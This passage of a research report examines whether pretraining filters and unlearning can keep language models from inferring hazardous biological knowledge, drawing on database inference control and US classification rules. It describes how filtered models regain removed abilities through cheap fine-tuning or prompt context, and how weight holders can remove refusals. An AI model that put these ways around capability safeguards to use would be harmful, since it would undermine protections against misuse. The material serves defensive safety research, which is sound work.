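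The filter gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of forget papers, and the filtered models did well on them when they could read the abstracts. Because each abstract contained the answer, the test measured reading more than inference, but it confirms on realistic material that a prompt can supply what a filter removed. Circuit breaking reduced scores on this test, but no combination of defences held up against a user who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

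### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter keeps pages that contain too few relevant sentences to be flagged, but those sentences can add up across many pages. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned some basic French from English documents because a few of them quoted a French phrase or two (Radford et al., 2019). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives this as one reason to filter individual tokens.

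The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous field and tried to remove knowledge of it while preserving biology. To label tokens, they looked for internal features of an existing model that respond to medical content, marked the tokens that activated those features in a sample of documents, and trained a small classifier on those labels. They then tried two ways of filtering out the medical tokens during training. In the first, the model still reads a medical token but isn't trained to predict it. In the second, a placeholder replaces the token.

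The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers measured the damage by how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally badly. For the largest model with placeholders, this was about 1/7,000 of the power actually used, compared with about 1/30 for a document filter. Computing power for these models grows roughly with the square of their size, so these fractions correspond to unfiltered models of about 20 million and 330 million parameters.

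The largest filtered models also scored near chance on two multiple-choice medical exams, and those with token filtering did slightly worse in biology but not in other subjects. When the models answered health questions in their own words, token filtering reduced the correctness of their answers by a factor of ten or more. One model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

The placeholder method was also harder to undo. Restoring the lost ability took roughly four times as much fine-tuning text as it did for models that had read the medical tokens without learning to predict them. Rathi and Radford had warned, citing the experiments with hidden cities, that those models might still infer something about the missing terms from context. The difference fits that explanation, although they did not test it separately.

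The method depends on accurate labels. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then learns less about everything. A harder problem is that some text improves a model's medical ability without containing the medical content the classifier looks for. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this and argue from their results that filtering by content works well as an approximation at the scales they tried. When a hazard follows from harmless facts, the developer needs to find text that has no hazardous content.

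### Viral proteins

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models that work with biological sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and compared filters of different widths. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the database), and the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms (4.8%).

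One test measured how well the models predict the effects of mutations on a protein. Each model's score was the correlation between its ranking of the mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196. For the filtered models, which were trained without viral proteins, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (confidence interval 13 to 60%). On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

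This is the most direct measurement so far of how much a model infers about a removed field from what remains. The filtered models must have got that 36% from regularities that viral proteins share with other proteins. Part of it may come from the close relatives, which the filter in this comparison left in. The loss was also smaller on laboratory measurements of stability than on those of fitness, which makes sense if stability depends on physics common to all proteins and fitness depends on demands specific to viruses.

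A second result supports this. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins raised its average correlation for viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead by 0.091. On a separate collection of viral tests, the training closed only 33% of the gap. Training on unrelated text recovered nothing in O'Brien's experiment, but here the permitted data came from a neighbouring subject, as the remaining hints about a hazard would.

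The models seem to have been less able to infer knowledge about one virus family from data on others. When a filter removed data on only some families, the models lost ability mainly on those families, so data on the rest evidently did not make up for the loss. Most of the decline was on retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models had learned best.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which are mostly public, also restored the lost performance for at most $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an equivalent fine-tuning run on O'Brien's language models would cost about $50 for somebody who already has a suitable collection of papers. All the protein results come from one training run for each model size and filter, and these runs were shorter than those of the original models in this family.

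### Does filtering work better on larger models?

In both studies, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models got larger. Maiwald and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Roland and colleagues that found the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The trend is encouraging for developers, whose models are far larger.

However, the danger depends on how capable a filtered model remains, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models only measures how much the filter took away. The filtered protein models still got better at viral proteins as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford likewise describe their filtered models as improving on medicine at a lower rate. If both trends continued, filtering would look increasingly effective even as each new filtered model performed better on the filtered subject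 than the last.

Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that the trend reverses, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few passages that get past a filter or from a handful of examples in its prompt. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and O'Brien's had 6.9 billion, so neither study can rule this out.

### Filters in released models

Companies have published less than the academic groups. O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had said exactly what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. An Anthropic study from August 2025 covered information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi, who is affiliated with Anthropic, and Radford describe the document filtering in that study as highly effective.

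The developers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins from the open version's training data. Maiwald and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins and did little harm elsewhere. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. In 2025 another group fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded genomes and improved some of the abilities the filter was meant to prevent. Outside researchers cannot tell how much the filter had reduced the model's abilities, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

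### What a chance score leaves open

The filtered language models had to answer under conditions that make inference difficult. O'Brien's models chose answers without writing out any reasoning and had not been fine-tuned as assistants. Rathi and Radford's models were small and answered in short passages. Models combine separate facts far better when they write out their reasoning, so a larger model that could reason for a few pages might deduce some of what these models missed. To test that, a developer would have to filter the training data of a capable reasoning model and ask it the same questions.

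Many WMDP questions are about what researchers observed in a particular experiment, which can't be deduced from general biology. A model that failed these questions might therefore still be able to work out how to combine two techniques it knows.

O'Brien and colleagues deleted everything with the vocabulary of the field, so their result is evidence that text outside the field teaches a model little about what is inside it. The result doesn't show that a developer could delete only the dangerous documents and keep the rest of virology. They suggest that filtering worked for their subject, after failing for toxic language, because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from only a small share of the training documents. This is plausible for most facts in a textbook, but it doesn't describe a latent fact that thousands of harmless documents reflect.

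### Removing a result and asking for it again

A more direct test would pick a conclusion that is known to follow from other knowledge. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes one for a different purpose, which is to find out whether language models can make discoveries or only recall them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a result T and identify its forget-closure, F(T). This contains every statement of T, its paraphrases, the intermediate results that entail it, and the chains of reasoning that lead to it.
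2. Make the model unlearn all of F(T), and check that it has lost the material.
3. Give the model only permitted axioms and tools, and ask it to derive T in a form that a program can verify.

Yang suggests starting with algorithms and with mathematics, where software can check every line of a proof. A model could unlearn the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a string in a text, together with the explanations and code that lead up to it. Researchers would then ask the model for an efficient method of string search and run its answer on difficult inputs. Yang's proposal includes no experiments.

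The forget-closure of a fact contains what leads to the fact, whereas the deductive closure contains what follows from it. The forget-closure is larger than a blocking set because it includes every intermediate result, not just enough of them to break each route to the fact. It must exclude the axioms, or the model would have nothing to reason from. In mathematics, those axioms still imply the theorem, so removing the forget-closure does not count as deep unlearning.

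The interesting variable for safety research would be where the closure stops. Researchers could remove the result alone, then the intermediate results one layer at a time, and record when the model stops finding the result. That would show how wide a field a developer must remove to keep a reader of a given strength from inferring it. The best method would be to filter the training data and train from scratch, as in the proposed dye recipe experiment, because unlearning may leave traces of T or damage the model's reasoning. Yang lists checks for surviving traces, including questions that need the forgotten material as an intermediate step, but none is conclusive.

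Another way to filter is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. Every later discovery is then missing from its data, and nobody has to draw up a forget set. Tshitoyan and colleagues did this for materials with word vectors, and the same design would suit a language model. The test would be harder than one using a filtered modern corpus, because text from before a discovery holds far fewer traces of it. Success would therefore be stronger evidence of inference than success after filtering, and failure would be weaker evidence of safety. A misdated web page could still put the answer in the training data.

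### The cost to science, and marking instead of deleting

The tests of general ability found hardly any loss, but they would miss most of what a specialist needs, such as the knowledge of blood formation that a biologist might reasonably expect a model to have. O'Brien and colleagues say that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard tests do not detect, though they expect better classifiers to remove less text unnecessarily. Rathi and Radford's models lost medicine while retaining biology. That was the aim of the experiment, but a developer who removed a field this way in practice would deprive its doctors and researchers of a useful tool.

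One answer, suggested by Rathi and Radford, is to train two versions of a model and offer the filtered one to the public and the full one to trusted users. A developer could make the full version by training the filtered one further on the withheld text, which Rathi and Radford expect to cost much less than training from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a provider could also give trusted users a database of the withheld papers, since filtered models can use information in the text they are given.

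Lee and colleagues object to any deletion because it destroys content that has legitimate uses, and because a developer who changes the definition of a hazard has to train the model again. They also argue that a model needs to know hazardous material to refuse precisely. Their method, Token Inoculation, places a special marker before each hazardous sentence in a further stage of pretraining. In fine-tuning, the model learns to answer 2,000 hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse a sample of the same questions when it is absent. The company running the model never inserts the marker in public use, so the model refuses hazardous questions.

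On a model with 14 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%. That is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers, so it isn't evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Its average on general tests fell from 79.7 to 74.2, compared with 47.9 after ordinary refusal training. The best balance between the two scores varied with the model, and on one with 8 billion parameters the general average fell from 71.9 to 56.2. When the questions had no answer options, the 14-billion-parameter model refused 88% of the hazardous ones but also 30% of ordinary virology questions.

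Lee and colleagues also had three other language models check the answers for usable hazardous detail. These checkers found it in 13.8% of the answers from a model unlearned by representation misdirection, although most of that model's answers were wrong, and in 6.9% of the answers with Token Inoculation. This is a reason to be cautious about any chance-level score on a multiple-choice test, because a wrong answer in the model's own words can still contain something useful.

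Some evidence supports the claim that knowledge makes refusal more precise. When Lee and colleagues varied how many of the marked answers were correct, models that retained more hazardous knowledge confined their refusals more closely to hazardous questions (a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs). Rathi and Radford's results seem to contradict this. Their models trained with placeholders for medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions. They attribute this to the models only having to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The same models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a filtered model may be able to refuse a whole field but not just the dangerous part of it. Lee and colleagues did not compare their method with a filtered model.

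Token Inoculation protects only models whose weights stay with the company, because anyone who has the weights can insert the marker or remove the refusals. It also leaves every premise in the training text. The program that places the markers scores one sentence at a time, so it would miss a hazard that no single sentence contains. But Lee and colleagues conclude that the model refuses based on the answer it would otherwise give. If that is right, the refusal might extend to a dangerous answer that the model had worked out from unmarked sentences. An experiment with invented facts could test this by marking some hazardous conclusions in the training text and leaving others for the model to infer.

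## How secrecy rules and database security treat items that are sensitive only together

Decades before large language models, officials who classify documents and engineers who run databases had to deal with items that are sensitive only together. Most of their remedies work only if one organisation controls all the items.

### Classifying a compilation

The United States government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage its release would do to national security. President Obama set the rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) publishes. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that

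- meets the ordinary standards for classification, and
- does not appear in the individual items.

The second condition is close to the definition of joint implication. Under the first, only an "original classification authority", meaning the president, the vice-president, an agency head or an official with delegated authority, may decide to classify the information. To justify the secrecy, that person must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence sources, and the government must own it, control it or have had it produced. Officials may not classify information when there is significant doubt.

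The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) says that having a large amount of data in one place is not reason enough to classify it. Officials must record which combinations are classified so that staff who write later documents can recognise them. The manual also lists questions for officials deciding what to classify, including whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence". Under the department's *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012), staff who take an extract from a compiled document must check the explanation on the document to find out whether the extract is classified too.

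### The case for classifying a part instead

Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, argued that officials should not classify compilations of unclassified items at all. Quist was a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a Department of Energy nuclear site. He reasoned that an adversary can collect the unprotected parts and make the same compilation. If a compilation does reveal a secret, he argued, someone earlier failed to classify at least one part that should have been secret.

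He based this on what the department calls the keystone principle, that nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. In the terms used for deep unlearning, officials must classify a blocking set. Quist also held that, when judging what a part reveals, officials should assume a reader who is an expert in the field and knows everything related that the government has already released.

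A 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin, which Quist quotes, applied the principle to redundant evidence. One production record might reveal only a minor quantity, but enough records together would reveal a significant total. The commission's solution was to give the higher classification to enough records that nobody could work out the total from the rest. This can mean classifying most of the records. If any four of a factory's twelve monthly records reveal its output, officials must classify nine.

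Quist also argued that since one unclassified item does no damage, any number of them must add up to no damage. This fails when items are informative only together, as two coin tosses are about their XOR. His keystone argument still holds, because once the other pieces are public, releasing the last one does all the damage.

Quist then considered whether many secrets at one level should together count as a secret at the next. If releasing a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage and releasing a Secret item does 100, then 100 different Confidential items would deserve the protection of one Secret item. Quist thought this sound in theory but unworkable. An employee cleared only for the lower level might read one report with 60 items and another with 50, and would then hold Secret information without permission. He also cited an unanswered question about missile silos. If the location of one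 silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, what is the status of 23 locations, or of 499?

### The mosaic theory

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request a federal agency's records. Agencies may withhold information that is properly classified under an executive order, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains in *Exemption 1*. They often justify refusals with the "mosaic theory", the argument that a harmless-looking item may complete a picture an adversary is assembling. A federal court wrote in 1978 that gathering foreign intelligence had become "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work.

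Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. Courts have also used similar reasoning to limit what the government may do. In 2010 a federal appeals court relied on it in a case about prolonged tracking of a suspect's car, and emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* points out that the court compared its reasoning with the theory the government invokes in secrecy cases.

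Quist describes a 1978 case in which a court let the National Security Council withhold a list of its memoranda, including the unclassified titles. The government argued that the full list, which gave the titles in chronological order with dates, would show a foreign analyst which issues worried the United States and how it reacted to events. The court left open whether someone could obtain the unclassified titles in scrambled order.

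A 1982 case concerned a reporter's request for the readiness ratings of all 168 of the Army's major combat units. A regulation appeared to make the rating of any single unit unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Army to release the list, partly because different people could obtain the ratings by asking for one unit each. The Army replied that it would soon have noticed such requests and stopped answering them. An appeals court reversed the decision, relying on sworn statements from three generals that the Army had always considered the information classified.

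In a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article, David Pozen accepted that the mosaic theory is essentially valid but argued that agencies apply it in ways nobody can falsify, which invites excessive secrecy. To test an agency's claim, a judge would need to know which other pieces the adversary has and how they fit together. If the agency need not identify those pieces, it can claim that almost any record might complete a mosaic. Pozen wanted judges to examine these claims more closely, and WNYC Studios reported his view that the theory is by nature especially prone to abuse. Agencies have relied on the theory more often since the attacks of September 2001, according to Just Security.

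The government replies that judges are badly placed to assess whether records are sensitive in combination. A judge sees a few records, whereas an agency knows the field and has some idea of what adversaries already know. A federal court accepted this argument in 1972, writing that what seems trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to someone with a broader view. An agency also cannot always describe the related information without disclosing it.

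Both sides have a point, but agencies could test part of the claim more often than the dispute suggests. An agency could give the records to an expert without inside knowledge and see whether the expert reaches the alleged conclusion, much as the Livermore laboratory did with bomb design. If the expert reached it, the claim would gain support, but a failure would show only that this expert could not infer it. The test would also not show what an adversary already has, which the parties often dispute.

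### Aggregation and inference in databases

Database engineers distinguish the aggregation problem, in which a user may see each item but not the whole collection, from the inference problem, in which a user works out a restricted item from permitted ones. The usual example of aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone directory. Staff give out single numbers freely, but the full directory would reveal the agency's size and how its departments are organized.

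Suppose a firm's payroll database never displays one person's pay but gives totals for any group of at least five people. A user makes two requests:

| Request | People | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the design department | 7 | £312,000 |
| Designers who joined before this year | 6 | £265,000 |

Mara is the only designer who joined this year, so she earns £47,000. Both requests satisfy the rule, and each total alone reveals little about her. Raising the minimum group size would not help, because the user can add the same hundred colleagues to both requests and subtract one total from the other as before.

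### Tracking queries and restricting the link

A database can guard against this by keeping a record of past answers and refusing any request that would complete an inference. For totals, a program can check this with linear algebra by writing each answered request as a row, with a 1 for every person included and a 0 for everyone left out. If some combination of the rows leaves a single 1, the answers reveal that person's pay. Here the rows are 1111111 and 1111110, and subtracting the second from the first leaves only Mara's 1.

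The record has to cover everyone who might share answers. The Army's claim that it would have noticed requests for one unit at a time assumed the same kind of tracking, which a group of reporters might have evaded. The program also can't track what users learn elsewhere, such as who joined this year.

Refusals can also leak information. Suppose the database has revealed that three partners share £150,000 in bonuses, and a user asks for the largest bonus. If the answer is £50,000, all three must have received the same amount, so the database refuses. If it refuses only in that case, the user can infer from the refusal that each partner received £50,000. A safer program decides without looking at the true answer, and refuses whenever any answer consistent with the earlier ones would reveal somebody's bonus. It therefore refuses many harmless requests.

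Another remedy is to restrict the item that links the others. If the database hides joining dates, the user can no longer ask for a group that leaves out only Mara. A firm can also publish a list of staff and a list of salaries by employee number while restricting the table that matches numbers to names. This use of the keystone principle fails if the link is available elsewhere, for example in a newsletter that welcomes Mara to the department.

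### The privacy budget

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits the total that a database discloses and makes no assumption about what users already know. A program adds random noise to each answer. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be the program that produces the noisy answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

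P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A small ε (epsilon) means that the answers would look almost the same if any one person's record were removed. If a program makes k releases with separate random noise, each at ε, the factors by which one record can change the probabilities of the answers multiply to at most e^(kε), so the combined ε is at most kε. The database operator sets a total budget for ε and stops answering when the releases have used it up.

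If each release has an ε of 0.1, ten releases have a combined ε of at most 1. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that Mara's record was in the database could then become at most 23% sure. After fifty releases, the limit would be 94%, which is hardly any protection.

The noise makes totals less accurate, especially for small groups. If salaries go up to £100,000 and ε is 0.1, the standard method changes each total by £1 million on average. This hides Mara's salary but makes the design department's total useless. For a firm with 50,000 staff and a payroll of £2 billion, the same change would be only 0.05% of the total.

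Differential privacy limits what published totals reveal about any one record, but it deliberately leaves general patterns visible. If thousands of records reflect the same pattern, the totals will still show it despite the added noise. Differential privacy therefore protects a secret that depends on one record or a few much better than an unstated fact that many harmless documents reflect.

### Levels of risk for biological data

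Recent proposals would extend secrecy levels to datasets that could train biological models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a 2026 article in *Science*, proposes Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open, and controls would apply to the small share that could most help a model learn dangerous properties of pathogens.

The proposal's reasoning is about collections of data, because a model learns very little from a single measurement. But the proposal assigns levels by kind of data, so merging two low-level datasets would not obviously produce a higher-level one. Such a scheme could restrict a whole field of measurements, much as a broad pretraining filter does, but it would not catch a hazard that arises from combining datasets in different fields.

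A US Department of Justice rule, in force since April 2025, treats a collection of data as riskier than its parts, though it doesn't cover pathogens. It restricts transfers of bulk personal data to China, Russia and four other countries. Human genomic data generally count as bulk when they cover more than 100 Americans, and some other molecular data when they cover more than 1,000. Transfers between the same parties over twelve months count together, so a company can't avoid the rule by sending the data in small batches. The rule resolves the missile-silo puzzle with a numerical threshold, which is arbitrary but easy to apply.

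### One custodian or many

These practices amount to three ways of handling a combination.

| Way | Examples | What the custodian must control |
|---|---|---|
| Label the collection | Section 1.7(e), the agency directory | All the items, or enough of them that nobody else can compile the rest |
| Restrict the link | The keystone principle, hidden joining dates | Every copy of the linking item |
| Cap the total disclosed | The privacy budget, the genomic data rule | Every release that counts towards the total |

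Labelling and capping depend on one custodian controlling the collection. A secret label on a compilation achieves little if anyone can gather the same items from a library. In 1987, a court reviewing a Defense Department bulletin of research abstracts asked the trial judge to determine, among other things, how many of the entries also appeared in a public catalogue. A cap also fails if two organisations publish figures about the same people, because each can stay within its own limit while readers combine the disclosures.

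Restricting the link requires less control, because the other items can be public and belong to anyone. But somebody must be able to withhold the link, which is difficult after publication. Under the executive order on classification, officials may reclassify information they have properly released only if they can recover it without drawing undue attention. For the Department of Defense, this means that most holders are known and officials can retrieve every copy. Independent research by people without access to related classified information usually stays outside the classification system too, unless the government acquires rights in it or the researchers ask for protection. Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate law, which the government invoked against *The Progressive*.

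Public text has no custodian who could meet these conditions, because thousands of publishers hold copies and no one records which passages a reader has already seen. But a developer controls its own copy, so it can withhold a linking item from a model even though the item stays on the web.

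## Can a forget set include documents that are hazardous only together?

A developer controls the training corpus and can withhold any page from it, including one that is harmless by itself. Even so, there is a simple argument that a forget set cannot deal with hazards in combination:

1. A document enters a forget set because of what that document contains.
2. Some hazardous conclusions follow from documents none of which contains them.
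3. Models can draw such conclusions.
4. So the conclusion survives when the developer removes the forget set.

One example is enough to establish the second step. Toxic molecules that follow from high-school chemistry are probably one, and the Livermore bomb design is another if the physicists used only harmless sources. Nobody knows how many serious hazards are of this kind. The experiments with hidden cities and two-hop questions support the third step, although they used harmless and mostly simple material.

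The fourth step does not quite follow from the other three, because a forget set chosen by content may accidentally remove premises without which the conclusion can't be inferred. A page that states a dangerous conclusion might also be the only page to report a measurement that the inference needs. A filter that removes a whole field deletes many premises that nobody had recognised as premises. The argument shows only that the conclusion can remain inferable. Whether it does depends on where the premises are and whether the first step is true.

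### Choosing a document for its role

The formal definition of unlearning allows a forget set to include documents that are hazardous only together, because the set can be any part of the training data. Exact unlearning removes that data's influence whatever the developer's reason for choosing it.

Yoon and colleagues use "derived capability" for an ability that a model plausibly gained from the forget set and that extends beyond the examples in it. They include abilities that come from the forget set's interaction with the rest of the training data. Suppose the forget set contains only the freight company's table of distances from Madrid. A model that could locate Depot 17 gained that ability from the Madrid table in combination with the others, so the ability is a derived capability of the Madrid table, and a model retrained without the table would mostly lack it.

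A forget set can include documents that are hazardous only together. The developer has to choose a blocking set, in which each document is included because of its role in an inference.

The first step is, however, close to an accurate description of what developers do. Barez and colleagues define the goal of unlearning for safety as a model that no longer shows any knowledge or behaviour demonstrated in the forget corpus. That goal doesn't cover a conclusion that no document in the corpus demonstrates.

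*From Domains to Instances* (2026) formally defines the two usual kinds of request. The first targets a domain, such as Harry Potter. A function assigns each sentence or paragraph to a domain, and the forget set is everything assigned to the target domain. The second targets a single statement, such as Ron's age, and the forget set is every training example that matches it. In both cases, the ideal forget set also includes all other text with the same information.

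That addition covers paraphrases but not premises. The Madrid table contains different information from the statement that Depot 17 is in Lisbon, and a function that reads one paragraph at a time would assign the table to freight.

### What a list of premises costs

To choose documents for their role in reaching a hazardous conclusion, a developer has to know the conclusion and every route to it. They could work backwards from the conclusion for a weapon that experts already understand, but not for a hazard that nobody has noticed. If a model draws a dangerous link of the kind Swanson looked for, the developer may first learn of it from the model's output.

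Missing a single route can be enough to fail. If a conclusion has 20 separate routes and the developer has a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all 20 is about 36%. The odds of blocking every route are probably better, because real routes often share premises, so removing the premises of the known routes will break some of the unknown ones.

The list would itself be hazardous, because it would contain the premises of a dangerous conclusion, sorted by route, and nothing irrelevant. It would save a reader even more work than the bibliography that government reviewers cut from the Livermore report.

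Bogen and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with filters on a model's output. A filter that keeps pictures of Spiderman from users must be able to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole still contains what the developer wanted to remove. When Facebook tried to stop the spread of intimate images posted without consent, it asked users to upload the images to another of its tools so it could identify copies. A developer could at least destroy a list of premises after filtering the corpus, but would need to write it again for the next model.

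Each document in such a forget set also has harmless uses, and deleting it helps only by keeping it from being combined with the others. If a single hazard depends on a premise that appears in few documents, the loss may be a few papers that only specialists would miss. These losses add up over many hazards, and whoever compiles the set has to decide which specialists lose papers.

Finally, the list goes out of date, because the routes depend on what the reader can infer. Barez and colleagues expect that choosing what to unlearn will take several rounds, as developers discover new ways for a harmful ability to appear. They compare this to designing rewards in reinforcement learning, where developers often have to revise the reward after a system finds an unexpected way to exploit it.

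Each round of unlearning also does some damage, so a developer who unlearns repeatedly on the same model starts each new round with a model that the previous one made worse. Once a developer has published a model's weights, further rounds won't change the copies people already have.

These drawbacks make a list of premises a poor general method, but it might still work for a few very grave, well-understood hazards, particularly where every route to the conclusion needs some measurement that few papers report.

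### Inventory or sample

So far, this report has treated the forget set as a list of exactly what the model should lose. Exact unlearning and pretraining filters use it that way. Methods that adjust a trained model may instead use it as a set of examples of a topic, and suppress the model's knowledge of the whole topic. If so, it would matter much less whether the set includes any particular premise.

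In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid a random 30% of the tokens in each biology paper in the WMDP forget set, then used the damaged papers to apply representation misdirection to a model with 7 billion parameters. They also had a language model paraphrase the papers.

| Forget set | Accuracy on hazardous biology | Accuracy on general questions |
|---|---|---|
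| None (original model) | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Intact papers | 32.3% | 56.9% |
| 30% of tokens hidden | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Rewritten papers | 31.4% | 56.8% |

Hiding up to 30% of the text made almost no difference to unlearning, but hiding more made it noticeably weaker. The models that unlearned the partly hidden papers also made errors that overlapped by more than 93% with those of the model that unlearned the intact papers. Two unrelated sets of errors of this size would overlap by about two-thirds.

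To explain this, Wang and colleagues had a language model pick out the words in each paper that mattered most for biosecurity. Unlearning with those words alone worked about as well as unlearning with the full text. They conclude that the methods respond to deep meaning rather than surface wording. But the idea that the methods respond to vocabulary seems to fit the result at least as well, since a list of technical terms keeps a paper's vocabulary but loses most of its claims. Given a passage on vaccine delivery, the unlearned models produced mostly punctuation and line breaks, as one would expect if they had learned to produce nonsense whenever such vocabulary appears. On either explanation, the individual facts in the papers matter little to the unlearning.

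*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar result for whole documents. Unlearning with a random subset of the forget set could work as well as using all of it. This held for two unlearning methods and on two benchmarks, WMDP and MUSE (which uses books and news).

A forget set need not contain real documents. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, only the name of a subject. The model divided the subject into 10 parts, listed 20 points on each part for each of four reading levels from elementary school to doctorate, and wrote five textbook chapters on each of the 800 points. The researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences as the forget set. They compared it with existing forget sets on two models and three unlearning methods, for six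 comparisons per subject. Their score rises when accuracy on the subject falls and drops when general ability falls.

The textbooks worked better than excerpts from the Harry Potter novels in all six comparisons. In cybersecurity, they worked better than the WMDP set in two comparisons and came within a point of it in three more. In biosecurity, they worked worse than the WMDP set in five of the six. With representation misdirection on Llama 3, for example, the WMDP set's expert papers reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 71% to 28%, while the textbook reduced it only to 49%.

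Zhu and colleagues describe the textbooks as comparable to expert sets overall, but this overstates how well they work for biosecurity. A subject's name seems to be enough to generate a forget set when both models know the subject well and nearly everything about it is widely available. For specialised science, the contents of the papers apparently still matter, so the forget set serves partly as a list of what to remove.

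### Forgetting that does not spread

*Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) found much less spreading. The study used a model that had learned facts about invented authors, and sorted 15 questions about each of 20 authors into three groups of five. The first group covered learned facts that were in the forget set, the second covered learned facts that were left out of it, and the third covered facts the model had never seen.

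The researchers ran 60 steps of gradient ascent on the first group. The average probability of the right answers in that group fell from nearly 1 to 0.31. It fell to 0.62 for the omitted facts about the same authors, and to 0.66 for facts about other authors, which the researchers wanted the model to keep. The omitted facts were therefore affected hardly more than facts about other authors. If unlearning a sample of facts about each author had extended to the rest, the model should have forgotten the omitted facts too.

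When the researchers added the never-learned facts to the forget set, the figure for the other authors fell further, to 0.41. Training a model to forget what it doesn't know still changes its parameters, and here it damaged unrelated knowledge.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Facts about an invented author are arbitrary, and knowing the author's birthplace doesn't help predict a book title, so training does little to make a model store them in a connected way. Biology, by contrast, has a shared vocabulary that a method can use. Kim and colleagues also used a different method, and their requests covered five facts per person, not thousands of papers. None of the studies varied these conditions together, so it is hard to say which matters most.

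If the spreading depends on shared vocabulary, it would tend to fail when a hazard comes from combining premises from different fields, because those premises usually don't share vocabulary.

Kim and colleagues propose building the forget set from the model's own answers. They ask the model about a named person, break the reply into single facts, and ask follow-up questions, such as when a book mentioned in the reply came out. They then sample several answers to each question and drop facts that the model does not give consistently. They treat the remaining facts as the model's knowledge, whichever documents those facts came from.

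This avoids the first step of the argument in a different way. If a model has already inferred a dangerous conclusion during training, as GPT-3.5 inferred the identity of City 50337, that conclusion could enter such a forget set even though no document states it. The developer would not need to know how the conclusion can be inferred, but would still need to ask the model about the right subject.

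Unlearning the conclusion has two problems. The model keeps the premises, so it may deduce the conclusion again. And if the model has not yet drawn the conclusion, but would if a user asked, it has never learned the conclusion, and unlearning it may only cause damage. Even with plain facts, it is hard to keep things the model never learned out of a forget set. In the group's own test, the model had not learned 54% of the items in the forget set that their procedure built, compared with 91% for a simpler procedure in which a language model listed facts freely.

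### Which topic a combination belongs to

A forget set is a sample of the knowledge a developer wants to remove, but when a hazard arises only from combining documents, it isn't clear what to sample. Suppose a developer wants to keep a model from locating Depot 17, which is in Lisbon, and has it unlearn a synthetic textbook on the city. The textbook would cover trams, tiles and the 1755 earthquake, but not the depot. Afterwards the model might be unable to name the depot's city but still able to say how far it is from Madrid, Paris and London, and a user could locate the depot on a map from those distances.

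The developer could instead use the three distance tables as the sample, but their subject appears to be freight or distances between European cities. If the unlearning spread to the rest of that subject, the model would lose useful knowledge. If it did not spread, the forget set would again have to list every table, so the developer would need to have found them all.

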